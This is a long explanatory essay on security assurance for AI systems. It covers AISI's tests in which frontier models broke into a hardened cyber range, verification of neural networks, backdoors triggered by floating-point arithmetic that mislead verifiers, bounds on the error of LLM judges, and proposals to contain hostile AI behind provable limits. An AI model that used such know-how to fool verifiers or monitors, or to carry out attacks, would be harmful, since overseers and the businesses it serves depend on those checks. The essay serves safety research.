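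Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the many caveats AISI attached to these results. The models ran without their usual safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

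The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI described its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve the models' results.

These tests concern conventional networks, so they do not show how quickly a model could persuade the refund agent to make a payment. But they show that an attacker's effort may now be easier to measure in money or computation than in days. If a human tester costs $1,000 a day, 30 person-days cost as much as about 180 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. An attacker could start all of these runs at once and have most of the results within a day or two. The points that evaluators award for elapsed time would then be a poor measure of the attack's difficulty.

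The search bound can be expressed in any unit. If an automated search costs $30,000 and finds nothing, the 95 per cent upper bound is one find per $10,000 of computing. This figure is meaningful only if the report names the model and the spending limit for each run, because both can decide the outcome. In its time-horizon tests, AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy, so that limit would have stopped a typical run after about 3 per cent of the tokens it used.

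The assumption of equal skill is even less reliable when the searcher is a machine. A laboratory that had tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol alone could have repeated the search many times, found nothing and calculated a reassuring bound that would have been useless against GPT-6 Astra. Repeated runs of one model are also likely to miss the same things, so they are a poor substitute for a varied team.

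### Automated auditors

Supporters of fixed-time audits can reply that auditors have access to the same models. AISI observes that frontier AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers. In twenty-five days of work, human experts might now run thousands of automated attacks and study the most promising ones.

Auditors have some advantages over criminals. A criminal using a public version of one of the strongest models must first get around its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI released a security version of GPT-5.5 only to security professionals. Auditors may also have privileged access, and the shop can fix what they find before launch.

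Forecasts of rare behaviour could help auditors decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts could guide the choice between a cheap model that writes many attacks and an expensive one that writes fewer but better attacks. The forecasts picked the right model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking whichever model was more often right. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

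But automation speeds up some parts of an audit more than others. AISI needed five months to prepare a test that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in hours. In an audit of the refund agent, a program can recognise an unauthorised payment immediately, but a person may have to read thousands of replies to decide which ones mislead. An attacker has less to judge, because he knows his email worked when the money arrives.

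An attacker can also wait for better models. A system audited in March may be attacked in December with a much stronger model than the auditors had. Engadget reported that after Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Against such an attacker, a five-year certificate, which the EU's Common Criteria scheme allows, would need new tests long before it expires. Automation makes these tests cheaper, because the laboratory can keep its attack software and repeat the search whenever a stronger model appears. The laboratory could then record on the certificate which model last failed to break the system, on what date and with how much computing.

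## How far do proofs reach into a neural network?

The proof of the 200-euro limit concerns ordinary code. Suppose the shop also trains a small neural network to score refund requests for signs of fraud, and the payment software holds the money whenever the score is positive. The shop wants a proof that every request within a certain range gets a positive score.

Researchers can now prove properties like this for many small networks and for a few with more than a hundred million weights. But the properties are narrow, and most describe what happens when an input changes slightly or stays within a given range.

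### Searching every combination

A ReLU unit whose weighted inputs add up to *z* outputs *h* = max(0, *z*). It is on if *z* is positive, so that *h* = *z*, and off if *z* is negative, so that *h* = 0. If we fix which units are on and off, the network becomes a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether any permitted input leads to a bad score. An exact method does this for every combination of on and off, and ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

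Because the problem is NP-complete, this search can take far too long. Constraint solvers save time by ruling out many combinations together. Let *l* and *u* be the lowest and highest values that *z* can take, with *l* below zero and *u* above it. A solver can describe the unit with a switch *d*, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *u* · *d*, *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *d*).

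Setting *d* = 1 forces *h* = *z*, and *d* = 0 forces *h* = 0. The solver first lets *d* be any fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If even this looser version allows no bad score, the solver can skip the individual combinations.

Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for such problems a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

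### Pushing a range through the network

Bound propagation avoids the search. It takes the whole range of permitted inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Suppose the shop's network has two inputs, *x₁* between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x₂* between −0.1 and 0.1, and computes

*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), *h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*), *y* = *h₁* − *h₂* + 0.3.

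The simplest version keeps only the lowest and highest value at each step. The difference *x₁* − *x₂* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does the sum *x₁* + *x₂*. Both are always positive, so the ReLU units pass them on unchanged. This gives a lowest possible score of 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and a highest of 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. Since this range includes negative scores, the method fails to prove that *y* is positive.

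No actual request scores −0.1, however. For *h₁* to be 0.8, *x₁* must be 0.9, and for *h₂* to be 1.2, *x₁* must be 1.1. It cannot be both. A better version keeps the formulas that link each unit to the inputs:

*y* = (*x₁* − *x₂*) − (*x₁* + *x₂*) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2*x₂*.

The score therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves the property. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that many tools keep this link with zonotopes, which are shapes whose coordinates are sums that share terms. Here *x₁* = 1 + 0.1*a* and *x₂* = 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* lie between −1 and 1. The term with *a* cancels, leaving *y* = 0.3 − 0.2*b*.

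Both versions are sound. The condition for soundness, according to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), is that the calculated range at every step contains every value the real operation can produce. The interval version is incomplete because it failed on a network that has the property. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when the ranges become much too wide, but adds that they work well in practice.

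Keeping the links to the inputs is not always enough, because a unit that can be either on or off has no single linear formula. For example, if an input *z* lies between −1 and 1, the score *y* = 2 · ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(2*z*) + 0.2 is always 0.2, because the first two terms cancel. But a tool that bounds each unit separately with straight lines must allow for the first unit giving 0 and the second giving 1 when *z* = 0, so it reports that *y* could be as low as −0.8.

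Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem. If *z* is at least 0, both units are on and *y* = 2*z* − 2*z* + 0.2 = 0.2. If *z* is at most 0, both are off and *y* is again 0.2. If the tool still can't prove one of the halves, it splits that half again at another unit. With enough time, the method is complete, because every unit eventually has a fixed state. Good tools need few splits because they calculate tight bounds and choose the units that matter most.

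### Adding noise and taking a vote

Methods that follow every operation struggle with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed one that needs only the network's answers. It adds random noise to an input many times, asks the network to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let *p*, which must be above one half, be the probability of that answer and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The vote then gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

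*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the winning answer from all the others. Moving the input a distance *r* towards the boundary lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*) by *r*/σ, so the answer keeps its majority until *r* reaches *R*.

The formula is exact, but *p* has to be estimated from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. As with a clean series of test emails, this does not establish that *p* is 1, only that it is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.9931, at 99.9 per cent confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, the certified radius is 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius would be 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by only about half.

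The guarantee is therefore statistical, so a procedure with this confidence level may issue a false certificate up to once in a thousand attempts. It also applies to the vote, not to the original network, which means the user has to classify many noisy copies of the input to get each answer. The method works for networks of any design. Cohen and his co-authors certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of up to 0.5.

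### The distance limit is a threat model

Proofs of local robustness all have the same form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it for a network *f* and a known input *x̂* as

if ‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, then ‖*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ, for every *x*.

For a classifier, the second condition is usually that the answer stays the same. Choosing ε and a way to measure distance defines the threat model, in which the adversary may change the input by at most ε.

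A certified radius of 1.23 may cover very little. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two such photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If an attacker changes all the numbers equally, each can move by at most about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. Turning a single black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, which gives a distance of 1.73 and falls outside the certificate. A sticker on a road sign and a photograph taken from the other side of the street also fall outside it.

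Researchers can choose more realistic changes. One set of problems in the annual competition for these tools concerns a robot's camera that moves, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof covers everything that network can generate within a certain range, so its value depends on how well the generated digits represent real slanted handwriting.

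Choosing which changes a proof should cover is harder for text. If an email has 200 words, each with ten possible synonyms, there are about 1.3 billion ways to replace exactly three of them. A proof covering all of these would still not cover a customer who rewrites the email from scratch or starts with a forged note from the accounts department. Some small changes should also change the answer, as when a customer turns "I received the parcel" into "I never received the parcel". And if the agent's reply to the original email is misleading, a robustness proof only guarantees that its replies to the altered versions will be similar.

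### From the aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Katz and colleagues examined drone collision-avoidance networks that are now a standard test. One property to check, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Checking a single property took days of computing in 2017.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Three tools answered all 186 questions about the aircraft networks within 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the questions. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

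*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the regular track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets, containing 3,373 questions. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost and normally allowed six hours for each set. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

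| Networks | Weights | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
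| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Altogether the winner answered 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions concerned the tiny text classifiers, and without them the share answered falls to 91 per cent. The proposers chose many of the questions for their difficulty, so these percentages do not measure how often a proof would succeed for an ordinary network.

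The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The questions about VGGNet-16 allow changes to anything from one pixel to all of them, and a small change leaves most units firmly on or off. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but transformers, including language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers had already simplified the vision transformers to two or three layers, and these models classified only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

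Splitting makes a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses bound propagation without splitting, found only 544 proofs. Developers can also train a network to be easier to certify, but this makes it less accurate. Six of the competition's image classifiers were trained this way. Among those certified against changes of 2/255 to each number in the image, the most accurate was right 85 per cent of the time and had proofs of robustness for 60 per cent of test images. For changes of 8/255, the most accurate was right 58 per cent of the time and had proofs for 35 per cent.

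### Can the tools themselves be wrong?

A "proved" verdict from most of these tools is only as reliable as the tool. The organisers deducted 150 points for an incorrect result and awarded 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. The winner received one penalty, and another tool received 94. Some penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

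A false proof is much harder to notice than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may have a better method, or it may have a bug. The proposers of this question set had removed questions with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues include the proposers' warning that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties on other sets.

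Two sets address this problem directly. One contains logic puzzles with known answers that the proposer converted into networks, and the other counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. Better still, a tool could write out its proof for a small independent checker, as people do with Lean, which the organisers name as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, which came second without penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

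### Networks that run in rounded arithmetic

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly and rounds it down to 2⁵³. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and may do so in a different order each time.

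*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) explains that rounding can invalidate the guarantees verification tools claim to give. It considers one attacker who can only choose a finished network's inputs and another who can also choose the network's weights and design.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a tool can be sound for the network on paper but unsound for the network in use, even if the tool handles its own rounding errors correctly. They also built networks with backdoors that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these misled every tool they tested. A sum like the one above can act as a switch, giving 0 on one computer and 1 on another, and a large weight can amplify this difference enough to change the network's answer.

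An honest developer's network is unlikely to contain such a switch, and ordinary rounding errors are usually small. In the worked example, the score is always at least 0.1, so the result still holds if somebody also proves that rounding on the shop's computer never shifts the score by more than 0.01. But Szász and colleagues show that nobody can assume such a limit for a network from a dishonest supplier. One solution is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error. The seL4 team closed a similar gap by extending its proof down to the binary code.

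Rounding also complicates the search for counterexamples. In 2026 the competition's organisers stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted range, because otherwise two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. If a counterexample violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but tools that reported a proof lose no points.

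### Certificates for language models

Of the inputs used in the competition, those of the text classifiers are most like the refund agent's emails. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The proposers generated rephrasings of a sentence, took the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and asked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

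A proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that turned the sentence into numbers, and a rephrased sentence could fall outside the box. Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 contained counterexamples. Some of these may be lists of numbers that no real sentence produces, so this does not mean that 662 sentences have a harmful rephrasing.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that the language model itself gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, where an outside judge decides what counts as harmful. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose testers find three different misleading replies to the same email, with probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0004 and 0.0002. The total probability of a misleading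 reply is then at least 0.0016, because any replies the testers missed can only add to it. Signals inside the model guide the search, but the lower bound is valid even if they guide it badly.

A lower bound can prove that a model is too risky for a given use, but not that the risk is low. The upper bound still comes from sampling. After 1,000 harmless answers, the formula used by Nazeri and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 0.5 per cent at the 99 per cent confidence level. They also assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. That is reasonable for instructions on making a weapon, but an agent that misstates a refund deadline might correct itself in the next sentence.

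A proof can also cover the judge, a model that labels another model's replies as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes theory to such models. The theory puts an upper limit on a model's average error on new data, based on its error on the training data and the complexity of what it learned. The method gave useful limits, many of them tight, for five judges on four datasets without setting aside extra test data. Each limit covers the average error on replies from one fixed model, so it no longer applies if the shop's supplier updates that model or an attacker provokes unusual replies.

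A certificate can also cover a language model's proposals without covering the model itself. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), language models suggest designs, for example for drones and electrical circuits, and a separate program calculates from fixed inputs whether each design meets its goal. In tests with two models, this program never certified an impossible goal. A weaker arrangement, in which the model supplied the certified figure itself, produced one false certificate in 25 cases. The models did differ in usefulness, with Google's Gemini obtaining certificates for 44 of 50 achievable goals and Meta's Llama 3.3 for 33. The shop's payment software works on the same principle.

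### Proofs that use what a network has learned

Bound propagation does not use knowledge of how a network solves its task, and a proof that did might be shorter. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which method a network's weights carry out, could supply that knowledge. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and then proved lower limits on the models' accuracy.

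There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number in the list multiplies the work by 64. Someone who understands that the network gives most weight to larger numbers can instead prove facts about pairs of numbers and combine them. This takes far less computing but proves only a minimum accuracy, because the proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation of the network leaves out.

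Gross and his co-authors compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the many small errors that had no apparent pattern. In practice these may largely cancel out, but without an explanation for them, a proof has to add up their worst cases. Larger networks would probably have many more of these errors. The property was also easy to state, since everybody agrees which number is the largest.

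Later work handles larger models by proving much less about them. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified properties of attention heads in the 124-million-weight and 355-million-weight versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Attention heads determine which words in a text influence one another. One certified property is that a head keeps attending most strongly to the same word when the numbers representing the text change slightly.

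Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name, for changes of up to 0.0005. They could certify one head's behaviour on every sentence, but the other's on only one. Someone who looked only at the original sentences could have missed how fragile the second head was.

The certified changes are extremely small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. For deeper layers, the results also rely on an error that they estimate from samples and then increase by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sampled estimate is weaker than a proof. For the larger model, they certified 41 per cent of cases, taking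 about 45 minutes per sample, while a search for violations found none in 91 per cent of cases.

### What a general-purpose model would need

In a threat model for a general-purpose language model, the adversary would be able to write any text, continue the conversation for hours, and hide instructions in documents that the model reads. The table pairs some questions from such a threat model with the closest properties that researchers have proved or bounded.

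| Question in the threat model | Closest result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can any wording get a forbidden answer? | A small classifier keeps its label within a box around known rephrasings | Wordings outside the box, and the model that turns words into numbers |
| How likely is a harmful answer? | An exact lower limit and a statistical upper limit for one prompt | Every other prompt |
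| Will the safety filter catch harmful replies? | A limit on a judge's average error | Replies that an attacker has provoked, and new versions of the model |
| Does the model pursue a hidden objective? | An attention head keeps its focus under tiny changes | What the model does with the information |
| Can the model cause harm through its tools? | A separate program checks each proposed result | Harm that the program does not check for |

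Faster tools would narrow some of these gaps, perhaps by certifying larger boxes or bigger transformers. But they would not provide a mathematical description of all the wordings an attacker might use, and some of the requirements have no agreed definition.

The shop can still use today's methods if it gives a small network a narrow task. The network might calculate a fraud score from five figures, such as the amount and the number of earlier refunds, and the score should never fall when the amount rises. Tools in the 2026 competition can check such rules. The winner proved all 194 properties of a set of networks used in databases and video streaming, and some of those properties required a larger output for a larger input. But when the competition posed 50 similar questions about the aircraft networks, several tools found counterexamples for all 50. The shop would probably have to train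 its network to follow the rule before anyone could prove that it does.

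## Can the required behaviour be written down?

One line of mathematics can state the rule that a fraud score must never fall when the amount rises. The shop's rule against misleading customers can't be stated so simply, and any proof or test of it depends on the definition somebody chooses. Critics of formal proof for AI mostly accept the mathematics, but they doubt that anyone can describe the world and the harm to avoid well enough for a proof to be useful.

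### Two objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about systems of symbols, while safety depends on what happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 for bugs that could make it fail. They had no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that every transistor in its computer would work.

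Many of the dangers people fear from AI are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson gives the example of an AI system that designs a virus. He thinks researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict what a new virus does to people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce more than a million petabytes.

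A chatbot's developer also cannot know whether a reader will post an answer online, use it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Even a true statement can mislead people who encounter it out of context.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users and says he likes formal verification, makes a more general objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. Under Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, so he concludes that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time asking directly which harms to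 worry about and why they would or would not occur.

### Conservative models and narrow specifications

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the subject, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be right without being exact. If the model specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, the proof has to cover every temperature below 50, and nobody needs to measure the exact starting value. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero.

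For the virus, Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation than Dickson's. Researchers would model each viral protein next to each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, they would count the virus as unable to infect people. Because the filter is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This answers the objection about simulating bodies for only one kind of harm. A gene for a bacterial poison could pass the filter, because the poison can cause harm without a virus entering human cells. Somebody therefore has to decide which ways of causing harm the specification covers.

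Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal for provably safe systems, says in the comments on Ammann's post that critics misread the DNA example. He expects a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences and the synthesis machine to refuse all others. The machine would not have to work out which sequences are safe, only whether a sequence is on the list, which is an exact question. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies, because the hard judgement has moved to the board. But moving it there can be worthwhile, because the board can take months, consult outsiders and publish its reasons, whereas a machine that receives an order from a hostile AI system has to decide at once.

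Ammann also wants software to watch for events that the world model did not predict, and a simpler backup system to take over when one occurs. A proof then only has to show that the backup can always return the system to safety from its current state. The backup might hold a payment until a member of staff has looked at it. But the backup would come too late for a misleading email, because the customer may already have read it and given up the claim.

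Ammann herself does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. One commenter, whom others call Zac and who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates discuss only closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but invoke the dangers of powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the broad claims, but a narrow guarantee can still matter a great deal if it covers a DNA synthesiser or a power grid. It has to be judged by how much harm could be done through the system it covers.

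### The 200-euro limit as a theorem

Even an easy specification, such as the shop's refund limit, must be written with care. The earlier condition required each payment to be at most 200 euros or to have a signed approval. Proving it takes two lines, but a customer could still collect 900 euros for one order in five payments of 180. The proof would be valid, but the condition would be wrong.

A better condition limits the total for each order. For an order *o*, let *S* be the total that the payment gate, a small program between the agent and the bank, has committed to refunds so far. Let *L* be the highest total that staff have approved for that order, or 0 if they have approved nothing. The requirement is that, for every order and at all times,

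*S* ≤ max(200, *L*).

The gate handles requests for the same order one at a time:

1. It reads the order number and the amount *a*, and rejects the request unless the order exists and *a* is greater than zero.
2. If *S* + *a* is more than max(200, *L*), it rejects the request and tells the staff.
3. Otherwise it adds *a* to *S*, saves the new total, and only then sends the bank an instruction with a new reference number.

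The proof is by induction. Before the first request, *S* is 0, so the condition holds. Suppose it holds before some request. If the gate rejects the request, *S* stays the same. If the gate accepts it, the new total is *S* + *a*, which the gate has checked is within the limit. A new approval can only raise *L*. The condition therefore still holds after any number of requests and approvals.

In this proof, the language model only supplies an order number and an amount. The proof covers every value of both, so the total on any order stays within the limit whatever the model does.

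However, *S* is a number in the gate's records, and the shop cares about the money in its bank account. The check that *a* is greater than zero prevents one way the two could differ. Without it, the agent could request a refund of −500 euros, which lowers *S* to −500, and then one of 700, which raises it to 200. If the bank ignores the negative instruction, the customer receives 700 euros while the theorem remains true.

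Real payment code has similar gaps. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a formal model of a payment system that revealed seven of them, most with the same root cause. In the most serious, staff cancel a payment while the request to create it is still on its way to the payment provider. The researchers reproduced this with the unmodified code and an imitation of the provider's service. The provider's documentation does not establish which message takes precedence, so the researchers assumed the worse case. They reclassified another gap after an experiment in the provider's real test environment. The shop's gate could make the same mistake with cancelled refunds, so it should subtract them from *S* only after the bank confirms that no money has moved.

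The full claim about the shop's money therefore rests on these assumptions:

- The gate is the only route to the money. A separate program for cash vouchers would break this.
- The bank pays each reference number at most once, and never more than the stated amount.
- The agent cannot sign approvals or change the gate's records.
- The database saves every new total, even if the computer crashes a moment later.
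- The compiler, the operating system and the hardware run the gate as its authors wrote it.

Auditors can examine all of these, but the requirement itself still has two weaknesses. The theorem requires a staff signature but doesn't require the signer to have read the request, and somebody who approves 300 refunds an hour is probably not reading them. It also allows 200 euros in unapproved refunds on every order, so a thief who controls 500 customer accounts with one order each could take 100,000 euros. The shop could cap total unapproved refunds at 5,000 euros a day and prove the cap in the same way. It would still lose money to thieves, but it would know how much they could take before someone noticed.

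### "Never mislead a customer"

Suppose a customer buys a kettle on 1 March and it stops working in May. The agent replies, "Our 30-day return period ended on 31 March." A useful specification has to reject this reply even though it is true. Under EU law a seller is generally liable for faults that appear within two years, and many customers would conclude from the reply that they have no claim.

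The simplest requirement is that every statement the agent makes is true. The shop could check some statements, such as a delivery date or the price of a kettle, against its own database. But a program would first have to find the factual claims in ordinary prose, and the best programs for that are themselves language models. Even a perfect checker would pass the kettle reply, because every statement in it is true.

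The shop could therefore also require the agent to mention every fact that might change the customer's decision. The kettle reply would then correctly fail. But a complete list might include the statutory guarantee, the manufacturer's guarantee, the rules of the customer's credit card and the address of the consumer ombudsman. A reply that covers all of these in 40 paragraphs meets the requirement, but the customer may never reach the fact that matters. If the specification also limits the length, somebody has to rank the facts by importance, and the right ranking depends on what this customer already knows.

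The shop really wants a reply that doesn't cause or reinforce any false belief the customer has about the refund. This definition is close to the ordinary meaning of the word, but proving anything about it would require a world model that predicts what people believe after reading a text. A conservative model would have to allow for the most confused reader, and some reader will misunderstand almost any sentence, so the only agent that passes would be one that never replies.

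European consumer law asks whether a practice is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if the information is correct, rather than whether it would deceive the most confused one. The shop could measure this by showing each reply to 100 typical customers and calling it misleading if more than ten draw a false conclusion about their rights. This definition is exact enough for a test, but it requires a survey, and nobody can run one on replies to emails that customers have not written yet. Choosing the threshold of ten and which customers to survey also means deciding how much confusion is acceptable.

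To avoid the survey, the shop could train a second language model to predict its result, and require that this judge never label a reply as misleading. That requirement is a precise statement about a program, so in principle somebody could prove it. But the theorem would cover only the judge's labels, and an attacker or a badly trained agent could find replies that the judge accepts and customers misunderstand.

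Researchers who prove properties of smaller networks face the same difficulty. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that such a network works on lists of numbers, while the requirement concerns objects in the world, and a specification has to connect the two. The aircraft networks are a favourable case because their five inputs are physical measurements such as distance and angle, so the engineers who designed that software could write nine properties directly as ranges of these numbers. Nobody can write "the customer still has a claim" as a range of the numbers inside a language model.

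One attempt does succeed. The shop's lawyers could write 60 standard replies with blanks for dates and amounts, and the agent could only choose among them. Each reply would have a condition. For instance, the reply about the 30-day period could be sent only if the customer had not reported a fault, and it would always mention the guarantee. An ordinary program could fill in the blanks from the database and check the conditions. The lawyers would judge 60 texts once, instead of thousands of new ones every month.

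The agent would still have to recognise from the email whether the customer had reported a fault. To avoid this, the shop might have to ask customers to tick a box instead. Unusual complaints would go to staff, and the shop would lose most of the benefits it bought a language model for.

### Limiting a system and certifying its behaviour

The standard replies work for the same reason as the payment gate. Both limit what the language model can do, so nobody has to predict what it will do. Let *m* be anything the model might produce and *G*(*m*) what the surrounding software lets through. A limit is a claim of the form

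for every *m*, *G*(*m*) is safe.

Certifying behaviour means showing, for a model *f* and every input *x* in scope, that

*f*(*x*) is good.

Proving a limit requires a definition of "safe" that a simple program can apply to each output, but no knowledge of *f*. Such a definition exists for payments, because the harm depends on an amount and an account. The harm in a misleading email comes from what it says, so a program that blocked all misleading emails and allowed all others would have to solve the original problem.

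A limit also covers only the channels it controls. Hatfield-Dodds points out that people can easily turn an AI system that only gives answers into one that acts, by asking it for the best action as robot commands and running those commands in a loop. A gate on the developer's own robots would not affect a customer who does this with their own robots.

Advocates of proof see limits as a strength because they still work if the model becomes more capable or turns hostile. Ammann explicitly aims to contain powerful systems rather than change their goals. Critics reply that much of the value of such systems, and therefore much of the danger, lies in open-ended answers, which any useful gate would let through. The two sides disagree partly about how much useful work AI systems could still do if they could act only through channels with provable limits. One commenter asked Ammann's side what fraction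 of economically valuable work that would be, but nobody in the exchange offers a measured estimate.

### Where verified software has failed

Experience with conventional software suggests which parts of a guarantee deserve the most suspicion. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified programs that each run on several computers. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols.

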